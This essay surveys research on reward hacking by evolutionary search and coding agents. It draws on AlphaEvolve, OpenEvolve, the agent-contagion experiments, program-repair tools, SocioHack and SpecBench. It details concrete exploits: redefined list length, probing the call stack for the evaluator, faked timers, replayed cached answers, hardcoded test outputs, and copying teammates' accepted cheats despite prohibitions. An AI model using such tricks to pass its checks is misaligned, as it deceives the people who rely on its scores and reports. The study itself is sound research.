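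The damage measure has a more serious problem. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They add up the positive gaps and ignore the negative ones. To avoid dividing by zero, they add a constant of about 0.00000012 to each starting value. In the run with the lowest β, the gap at one point fell to about −3 million, probably because the model got every problem wrong in its first test. An accuracy of 36 percent divided by the constant is 3 million. Any correct answer after that first test would produce a huge negative gap, which would not count toward the total. This model, the least conservative, would then have a low damage figure almost regardless of how much it exploited the reward models.

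The gap was mostly negative in all three runs. By the paper's definition, this means accuracy had grown more than the reward, relative to their starting values, although the paper describes it as a sign that the reward was too generous.

The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied each model's word choices were. Before the second stage, entropy was nearly the same for all three models, at 0.81 to 0.82. During that stage, the most conservative model became slightly more varied, not less. The paper also states that entropy can't rise as β increases, but its proof shows that entropy can't fall. A more informative test would use the same penalty for every model in the second stage, repeat each run several times and report the accuracy itself.

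## Language models that write the candidates

In a search like FunSearch, a language model writes candidate programs and revises the ones that score well. The model's weights never change, so an exploit spreads through the stored programs rather than through its weights.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe what a user has to supply: a statement of the problem, a simple program to start from, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. The system then repeats four steps:

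1. It selects parents from among the better-scoring programs.
2. It puts them into a prompt with the problem statement, and a language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and computes its score.
4. The system stores the program, which can become a parent in later rounds if it scored well.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it write programs that search for a solution rather than programs that state one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and was scored on the best solution it found. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates with little compute. If the scoring formula is flawed, this inner search can find a solution that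 exploits the flaw, even though the language model never wrote an exploit.

### Exploits in a single edit

A language model makes changes that fit the logic of the program, whereas blind mutation makes random ones. If an exploit needs one particular line of 30 characters, blind mutation has to find it among about 2 × 10⁵⁹ possible lines, given 95 printable characters. Evolution normally finds such rare solutions through small changes that each raise the score, but half a line of code usually crashes the program or does nothing.

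A language model that has seen similar code can write the whole line in one edit. If it writes that line in one of every 1,000 programs, a run of 2,500 programs has a 92 percent chance of containing the exploit.

The model can also read the problem statement, which often suggests how the scoring works, and some systems let it open and run the evaluator's code. It can then write a program that passes the check without solving the task. Dharna and colleagues argue that pretrained models can "supercharge" old failure modes in this way. But a pretrained model's knowledge also makes genuine solutions easier to find, so the share of exploits doesn't necessarily rise.

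### Documented cases

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A Python program can define its own kind of list and choose what number the standard length function returns for it. If an evaluator uses that function to count the items in a solution, an empty list can pass for one with a million items. Blind mutation would have to produce a whole class definition by chance to do the same.

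Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" with several causes. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a finite number of points. If the points are a distance *h* apart, starting at zero, the function cos(2π*x*/*h*) equals 1 at each point and −1 halfway between them, so an evaluator that checks only those points would accept it. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

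*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In a related search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, AlphaEvolve sometimes hacked the metric by making prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the metric counted a missing response as a success.

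In the search for probes, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the researchers think much of the early improvement was luck, since a probe's score depends partly on its random starting weights. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores had random errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score would be too high by about 3.5σ on average. Averaging four training runs per design would halve this error. The researchers added more runs to the evaluation, but the designs still improved less on the held-out test than their scores had suggested.

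In the CloudCast task, a program has to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers, and its score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel read the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for this task and found some that exploited the evaluator (*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, 2026). One searched the call stack, the list of functions currently running, for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It then tried to use those functions to score different plans and submit the best. Such a program is useless as a planning algorithm because it depends on the evaluator testing it.

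Genuine CloudCast programs scored at most about 0.01, which means a cost of $99. Programs that hacked typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than about $66, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This filter misses exploits that score lower and would also reject a real breakthrough. The researchers applied it after the search, so exploits may already have served as parents for other programs.

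*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two more cases. The programs had to choose which parts of a text a language model keeps in its limited working memory. The evaluator accepted a program's list of parts to keep without checking that it fitted the memory budget, and evolution found a program that exploited this. The search used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve marks the part of the code that the model may change, but it did not enforce this restriction or mention it in its default prompt.

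### How often it happens

These sources show that exploits occur, but none gives a rate. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure, and Kramár and colleagues say surprising failures of this kind were common.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) tested coding agents that write fast programs for graphics chips, and its checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. The most common exploit, in 6.4 percent of submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. Another 3.3 percent replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times, and 2.5 percent moved work to where the timer did not measure it. In 1.6 percent, the program saved its correct answers during the accuracy check and replayed them during the speed test. The true rate may be higher, since these figures include only what the checks caught.

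*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) measured hacking in an evolutionary search. The system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to rewrite each parent program. The agent can read files, run tests and fix its own errors. The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. In some runs, a second agent read every new program and excluded suspected hacks from the pool of parents.

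| Model writing the programs | Access to records of past attempts | Programs per run | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score with checking | Best valid score without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.631 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.612 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.627 | 2.636 |

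The program counts and hacking rates are averages over two runs with checking. Since flagged programs could not become parents, the rates mostly reflect newly written exploits rather than descendants of earlier ones.

The stronger model hacked and the weaker one apparently did not. The checking agent used the weaker model, so it might have missed that model's hacks. But in the runs without checking, the weaker model's highest scores were all possible, while the stronger model's exceeded 10 billion. The difference is therefore probably real for this task, although the evidence comes from only two models and very few runs. The stronger model hacked twice as much when it had access to past attempts, but this could easily be chance.

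### How one inflated score spreads

Whether an exploit spreads through the population depends on how the search picks parents. Vesper uses OpenEvolve's default settings, which divide the programs into five groups called islands, each with at most five programs. The search has a 70 percent chance of picking the parent from the top fifth of an island, which is a single program. An exploit with the highest score therefore has a 70 percent chance of becoming the next parent as soon as it appears. In the evolutionary example, which had a population of 200 and chose parents from random pairs, a single exploit had only a 1 percent chance.

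Suppose every child of an exploit keeps the exploit and pushes out a genuine program. With *j* exploits among the five programs, the chance that the next parent is one of them is

0.7 + 0.3 × (*j* − 1)/4.

The island then takes about five new programs, on average, to fill with exploits. The islands form a ring, and the search regularly copies each island's best programs to its neighbours, so an exploit can reach all five islands in two rounds of copying.

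In some searches, the size of an exploit's inflated score affects how often it is chosen as a parent. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested several rules for picking parents from a population of 15. One rule uses only the ranking and picks the top program about half the time, however large its lead. Another, roulette-wheel selection, picks each program with a probability proportional to its score. If 14 CloudCast programs score 0.01 and an exploit scores 0.015, the exploit's chance is 9.7 percent, compared with 6.7 percent if all 15 had equal chances. Under the same rule, a circle-packing exploit that scores 10 billion would become the parent practically every time.

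An exploit can also spread when the program containing it appears in the prompt as an example rather than as the parent. In the OpenEvolve runs used for comparison with Vesper, each prompt included the three highest-scoring programs as examples. Random mutation often breaks an exploit while copying it, but a language model can reuse the idea in a different program. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that successive programs grew more alike during a search, and they suspect that earlier programs in the prompt were the cause. However, they measured general similarity and not the spread of exploits.

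A hack can displace real progress, as happened in the memory search. Its best program at iteration 1,073 used a promising new approach, which the search later dropped. The best program at iteration 1,264 was a hack, so the researchers reported the earlier program instead.

### Reviewing tasks and checking programs

To catch loopholes before the search starts, Bäuerle and colleagues gave their users a critique agent, a language model that compares the planned experiment with a list of known reward-hacking patterns. Users found it helpful, but hacks still commonly emerged during the searches. The researchers did not compare experiments with and without the agent, and they acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective. Many users instead ran a short trial, looked at how the search exploited the evaluator, and restarted with a corrected one.

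Vesper's checking agent reviews each program after the evaluator has scored it. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that this helped the stronger model, but the best valid scores were the same or slightly lower with checking. Checking used part of the budget, so those runs produced about a quarter fewer programs. Any benefit may also have been hard to see on this task, because the stronger model matched the best known results after about a tenth of its budget, possibly before any exploit had spread. An early exploit could do more damage on a harder problem.

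Making the evaluator stricter closes a known loophole completely if the new check is exact. The memory researchers made their evaluator reject any list of the wrong length, then corrected the affected programs and tested them again. Kramár and colleagues changed their metric to count a missing response as a failure, which they say mitigated the problem. Neither group measured how much its change reduced hacking in later searches.

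Some problems have a provable limit on the score. The 26 circles can't cover more than the square's area of 1, so the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must be an exploit, so the cut-off of 3 that Ishibashi and colleagues used in the runs without checking can't reject a real solution. The CloudCast cut-off could, because it is based on the scores that programs happened to reach. Even a provable limit misses small exploits, such as circles that overlap slightly.

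### Agents that copy accepted cheats

When agents share their work, an exploit that one finds is available to all. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the problem.

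Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' programs, with those that passed the visible tests automatically labelled "accepted". Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, and the results below come from several of those.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
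| Record shows an accepted cheat and a note that an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| Record shows a cheat after review by an AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The 33 percent in the second row was due to a sentence telling teams that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

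The accepted label on the recorded cheat probably influenced agents more than the method did. It showed them that the cheat would succeed, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised the number that cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60. Most agents could presumably work out for themselves how to return the expected wrong answer. Seeing the method might matter more for an exploit that is harder to invent.

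Team size matters when agents share a record. If each agent has an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 25 percent in a team of four and 69 percent in a team of 16. If 94 percent of those who see an accepted cheat then follow, about two-thirds of agents in the team of 16 would cheat in the next round on average, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone.

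Cheating also carried over to new tasks, but mainly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted exploit does not always spread.

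Warnings worked best before a cheat was accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12 percent when honest agents sent messages identifying the faulty test, compared with 30 percent without those messages. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent did so if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests.

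The design favours cheating because honest work could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also varied by model. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different order among models. They trained a small model until it hacked its tests, then gave its programs to other agents as reference code for new problems. When given ten of these programs, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85 percent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. A configuration file that changed test results spread to several models much more readily than a command that ended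 the program early, perhaps because the file looked like ordinary testing code.

Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of agents, each of which saw only the work of the agent before it. Across all problems, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks. On problems for which the models rarely found genuine solutions, hacking persisted in several chains after the original source of the hacks had left, and in one it grew as the code gained more persuasive justifications. When an agent reviewed the code, fewer hacks got through, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

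## Different searches on the same objective

Few researchers have run several kinds of search against the same measured score. The main comparisons come from work on repairing faulty programs, finding loopholes in simulated regulations, and building large programs that must pass a set of tests.

### Repairing faulty programs

An automatic repair tool starts with a set of tests and a faulty program that fails at least one of them. It tries small changes, called patches, and accepts a patch if the changed program passes every test. The designers want the bug fixed, but the tool only measures how many tests pass. A patch that passes every test but leaves the program faulty is therefore an exploit.

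GenProg, an early tool of this kind, uses genetic search, with the number of passed tests as its fitness. In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues built RSRepair, which tries patches at random instead. RSRepair needed fewer attempts than GenProg on 23 of 24 real bugs in seven programs.

Selection helped GenProg so little because the score couldn't reward partial progress. A faulty program usually fails only one of its tests, so a passing patch scores just one point more than no patch. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that genetic search can easily turn into random search under these conditions. They examined the patches from both tools and from a third, AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

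| Tool | Patches examined | Pass every test | Pass, but only remove functionality | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

The tools had accepted all of these patches, but most did not even pass the tests and were accepted because the testing software was faulty. GenProg tested its patches for PHP, a programming language, with a script that was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch could crash the script, and GenProg counted some crashes as passes. Only 29 of its 196 PHP patches really passed. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked whether the program reported an error but not whether its output was right.

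The patches that did pass were mostly wrong too, and most of them removed functionality. If only one test uses a buggy feature, deleting the feature may be enough to pass. One such patch removed a faulty safety check and reopened a known security hole. Qi, Long and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, to see how well that would work. It found correct patches for three bugs and passing patches for 27, at least as many as any of the other tools.

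The patch totals don't show whether random or genetic search finds more exploits, because the tools produced several patches for some bugs and RSRepair was tested on fewer bugs. On the 24 bugs both tools were tested on, GenProg found passing patches for 12, and RSRepair for 10 of those 12. Both found correct patches for the same two bugs. That left ten bugs where GenProg's passing patches were all wrong and eight where RSRepair's were, so changing the search made very little difference.

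Better tests removed the exploits but didn't lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi, Long and colleagues corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced no patches. GenProg probably couldn't generate correct ones. A later tool, SPR, can generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs in the benchmark, but GenProg can generate only three of those patches.

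*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) found a similar problem in Java programs. Based on a manual check of 84 patches, it concluded that the tools could correctly fix nine bugs. In other cases, trivial and incorrect patches passed the tests.

### The same patches in a different order

Prophet shows that a search can avoid some exploits if it has information that the tests lack. It considers the same patches as SPR but tests them in a different order. SPR uses handwritten rules to decide which patches to test first. Prophet learned from programmers' past patches which changes are likely to be correct, and it starts with those.

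In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard compared SPR and Prophet on 69 bugs from the same benchmark, excluding 36 entries that were deliberate changes rather than bugs. Both systems search the same set of candidate patches, which contains a correct patch for 19 of the 69 bugs. SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 bugs and Prophet's for 15. Learning alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a version of Prophet that ignored how a patch uses the program's variables got only 10 right. The full version could, for example, identify a patch as suspicious if it made a function return before storing its result.

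Search order matters because wrong patches that pass the tests are so common. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, found that the candidates for one bug typically included no more than one correct patch. For most programs, they also included hundreds of wrong patches that passed, sometimes as many as a thousand. There were typically only tens for PHP, which has 8,471 tests, at least ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark.

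A programmer who reads up to ten passing patches for each bug, stopping at the first correct one, would find correct patches for 16 bugs after reading 84 patches in Prophet's order. In random order, the programmer would find correct patches for an expected 12.5 bugs after reading about 125 patches. Most of the difference comes from programs other than PHP. Many more wrong patches pass those programs' tests than pass PHP's.

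Long and Rinard also gave both tools more candidates. The baseline tools try changing the 200 statements most likely to contain the bug. The largest version considers 2,000 statements and more kinds of change.

| Number of bugs | SPR, baseline | SPR, largest | Prophet, baseline | Prophet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates include a correct patch | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First passing patch is correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
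| First passing patch is wrong | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| No passing patch within 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The last three rows cover only bugs for which the candidates include a correct patch. The larger set has correct patches for five more bugs, but both tools fixed fewer bugs correctly. Some of the extra candidates used up the search time, and others were wrong patches that passed the tests before the tool reached the correct one. Prophet lost its whole advantage in the largest set. A learned ranking that works well on one set of candidates may therefore fail on a larger one.

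### Loopholes in simulated regulations

SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, tests how many different exploits a search can find, whereas a search in program repair stops once it has found a passing patch. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) based 32 of the systems on real regulations that were later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and kept them as a list of known loopholes. In 20 synthetic systems, they planted types of loopholes known from research on regulation. They then rewrote these 20 as fictional worlds with the same rules and loopholes.

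A language model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into a fixed set of actions, works out their effects and computes a score. The first model never sees the list of actions or how the simulation works, and nobody asks it to look for loopholes.

Liu and colleagues compared four searches, each with the same number of rollouts and with Qwen3-30B-A3B writing the plans. Best-of-N writes all its plans in one round. IterPrompt writes them over many rounds and, after each successful exploit, adds a rule against it to the prompt. Reinforcement learning gets the same kind of feedback and also updates the model's weights. EvoPrompt keeps a population and has a language model combine and change its members. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes each search found, averaged over the systems.

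| Search | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| IterPrompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning led by 7.5 points on the historical rules, practically tied with EvoPrompt on the synthetic ones, and trailed best-of-N by 8.5 points on the fictional ones. Averaged over all 72 systems, it found 56 percent of the known loopholes, EvoPrompt 55 percent, best-of-N 53 percent and IterPrompt 46 percent.

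The effect of updating the weights is clearest in the comparison with IterPrompt, because both searches had to work around a growing list of rules. Training raised recall by 18 points on the historical systems, 5 on the synthetic ones and 1 on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that each planted system centers on one loophole, so there is little left to find after the first success. That may be why training helped less there, but it doesn't explain why best-of-N did better on the fictional systems.

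The wording of the rules also had a large effect. The synthetic and fictional systems contain the same loopholes, but best-of-N found 44 percent of them in one and 61 percent in the other. Rewording the rules evidently changed which plans the model was likely to generate.

Models trained only on historical rule systems found more loopholes in the synthetic and fictional systems than models trained directly on those systems. The best of them was more than 15 points ahead on both sets and also scored higher than every search in the table. This figure is for the best checkpoint, so it probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

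### Rewarding the next loophole

The reinforcement learner in SocioHack has an unusual incentive to keep exploring. A plan that breaks one of the added rules earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns

*R* = η + *q*,

where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, and *q* ranks the plan from 0 to 1 among the eligible plans in its group. An exploit that earned nearly 2 points in one round can therefore earn nothing in the next, while even the worst permitted plan earns at least 0.5.

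Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps making a successful exploit more common. SocioHack's added rules interrupt this and reward the model for finding something else. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how many exploits reinforcement learning would find if nobody kept correcting the score.

They may also be a weaker measure of breadth than they seem, because one plan can use several loopholes. In one of the historical systems, a single plan matched nine of the ten loopholes on the list. A search could therefore raise its recall by learning to combine many loopholes in one plan, without exploring more widely.

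When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five systems, the number of distinct exploits they counted reached 12 in one system and 65 in another. But many later plans kept an old exploit and changed only enough to satisfy the wording of the new rules, so these counts probably overstate how many substantially different exploits the model found.

Models found fewer loopholes when their sampling was less varied. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Across three of the historical systems, average recall was 70 percent at the usual temperature of 1.0. It fell to 67 percent at 0.5 and 57 percent at 0.3, and rose to 80 percent at 1.5. This pattern makes sense, but the evidence is thin. If each system has ten known loopholes, as the rounded results suggest, the drop from 70 to 57 percent is a difference of four loopholes out of 30.

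Even at the lowest temperature, the model found more than half of the known loopholes. Recall stayed between 67 and 73 percent across KL penalties of various strengths. Raising the fines in the scoring system delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed recall, even when the fines were 20 times as high.

The choice of model made only a modest difference. Four other open models, trained the same way, found 46 to 52 percent of the historical loopholes. Qwen3.5 did equally well with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

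The simulation limits how far these results apply to real regulation, where courts and officials can respond in ways that no fixed list of actions allows. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to match plans to known loopholes. Its matches agreed with the human verdict in 93 of 100 sampled cases, so matching errors could easily explain gaps of a point or less between searches.

### Three search loops around coding agents

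*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also studies programs that pass their tests, but here language-model agents write whole programs instead of small patches. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see a description of the program and a set of tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A hidden set of tests mainly checks whether the features work together. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

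They put three coding agents inside three search loops:

- Linear has the agent revise one program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the highest visible score.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions. It picks the most promising one and has the agent debug or improve it, and it can also start new drafts.

Nearly every combination scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores with all three loops. With Codex, AIDE had the highest hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap, and the two simpler loops did better on the hidden tests. So the ranking of the loops depended on the agent inside them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search loop matters less than the model's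 ability.

Three of SpecBench's four authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, so they had a stake in one of the loops. The results don't suggest that this helped AIDE, since it came out worst with OpenCode and SpecBench's most blatant exploit comes from an AIDE run.

In that run, Codex had to write a C compiler. At one point it had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Codex later produced a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. AIDE selected this version, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Autoresearch would have made the same choice between the two, because it also keeps the version with the highest visible score. Linear would have returned whichever version came last.

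### Longer search and stronger models

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every search step and found that the typical gap never reached zero. It grew late in the search with AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The worst tenth of gaps stayed large throughout and often grew.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to the SpecBench paper, measured this effect. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips over 100 steps of tree search. The hidden check tested whether the new program also made a whole neural network train faster. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved on the hidden one grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100.

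Some of these cases may not be exploits. A program can be faster and still make no measurable difference to a training run because it does only a small part of the run's computation, and the study would count that as hacking. With more steps, more tasks also show a visible improvement, so more can be counted as hacking.

In the same study, agents paused now and then to review their own work for signs of hacking. On the graphics tasks, the hacking rate was 78.5 percent without reviews and 61.5 percent when the agent had a 15 percent chance of a review after each step. A 10 or 20 percent chance did not lower the rate, so the drop at 15 percent could be noise. On a second set of tasks, reviewing every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

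In SpecBench, models with better scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps. Weaker models did almost as well on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

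### Hacking or unfinished work?

A program can have a large gap without any attempt to game the tests. Suppose each feature works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature passes 95 percent of the time, but a test that needs five features passes only 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of the time. The gap is about 18 points, even if the programmer never saw the visible tests.

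Zhao and colleagues' examples support this concern. They classified the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the features worked separately but not together, or the program failed on unusual inputs. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its features couldn't share information. It counts as an exploit, but a programmer who ran out of time could have written the same program.

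The clearest example is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers tested it on a different set of programs and never used SpecBench, so its gap of 14.5 points can't come from optimising against SpecBench's visible tests. Nearly all of the compiler's failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers, while 61 of the 299 hidden tests check whether the compiler detects errors. Some hidden tests therefore do more than combine features from the visible ones.

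Adding harder visible tests had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several others. If agents had only been ignoring requirements that earned no points, the extra tests should have helped more consistently. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the combinations are hard to program.

A small gap can be misleading too, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. It is therefore hard to tell why stronger models tend to have smaller gaps. They may exploit the tests less, or they may just leave fewer features unfinished. Counting deliberate exploits at each level of ability would help separate the two explanations.

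### What counts as an equal budget

Comparisons between searches usually give each one the same number of candidates, but one candidate can take much more computation than another. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this computation in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary searches, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task from the same model, GPT-5-mini.

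An evolutionary candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and an independent one between 4,000 and 6,000. Evolutionary candidates used more because their prompts contain the program to be changed and some earlier programs, while an independent sample needs only the task description. On average, one evolutionary attempt used enough tokens for 5.7 independent attempts.

With the same number of tokens and known exploits removed, evolution beat independent sampling by at most 5 percent in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were on the Heilbronn problem, a geometry puzzle about placing points in a triangle, where evolution was 23 to 28 percent better. The comparison somewhat favours sampling, because it stops where the independent samples run out, while evolution was still improving. The results also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's advantage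 averaged 30 percent across three of the tasks.

Exploits distorted the comparison more than the choice of budget did. In one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible, but the evaluator never checked that a program had scheduled all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only three and scored about five times as high as the best independent sample. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, AdaEvolve's advantage fell to 2 percent.

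The 8,000 independent samples apparently didn't include this exploit, or their best score would have been much higher. This suggests that evolution was better at finding it, but evolutionary runs rarely found it either. In their earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved and colleagues report that only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with a program that scheduled just three of the 300 transactions. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45, and EvoX's scheduled them all.

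The number of runs therefore matters as much as their length. If two of 40 runs contain an exploit, a researcher who picks one run at random has a 5 percent chance of seeing it. The chance rises to 15 percent with three runs and 44 percent with ten. According to Oved and colleagues, many studies use only one run and few use more than three.

How often a run ended with a flawed program also varied by task. In 22 of 120 runs on a scheduler for language-model servers, the highest-scoring program answered only 2 percent of requests, though a separate check then excluded it. In the two mathematical tasks, whose evaluators checked the solutions fully, no run ended with an exploit.

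Reinforcement learning also used more computation than best-of-N in SocioHack, although both had the same number of rollouts. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so a rollout in reinforcement learning takes roughly four times as much as one in best-of-N, not counting the simulator. With four times as many samples, best-of-N would probably have found more loopholes, and it might have trailed by less on the historical rules.

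The SpecBench agents ran for similar lengths of time, but Zhao and colleagues spent about $51 per run on Codex, $3 on Claude Code and $2 on OpenCode. Comparing the loops within one agent avoids most of this imbalance, although one loop may still use more tokens per step than another.

Which search is more likely to find an exploit can depend on whether the budget is measured in candidates or tokens. Suppose an evolutionary search produces an exploit in one of every 1,000 candidates and independent sampling produces one in every 5,000. With 1,000 candidates each, evolution has a 63 percent chance of finding the exploit and sampling has an 18 percent chance. If sampling gets 5.7 times as many candidates for the same number of tokens, its chance rises to 68 percent.

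## Does smarter search produce more exploits?

The claim that smarter search produces more reward hacking rests on a short argument:

1. Most measured scores have exploits.
2. A better search finds solutions with higher scores.
3. Exploits often score at least as well as intended solutions, or are easier to reach.
4. So a better search finds more exploits.

The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a better search may also reach intended solutions that a weaker one would miss.

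### Testing the premises

Exploits seem to be common. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites an auditing tool that got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks for AI agents without solving the tasks. It also cites an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, which found that an attacker could hack 16 percent of them after reading only the task description. An attacker who also explored the environment would presumably find more. Not every score has a known exploit, though. In the study by Oved and colleagues, no run on the two mathematical tasks ended with an exploit.

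A search that is better at raising the score finds higher scores almost by definition. But people also call a search smarter when it uses a larger model, receives more information or reasons for longer, none of which necessarily raises the score.

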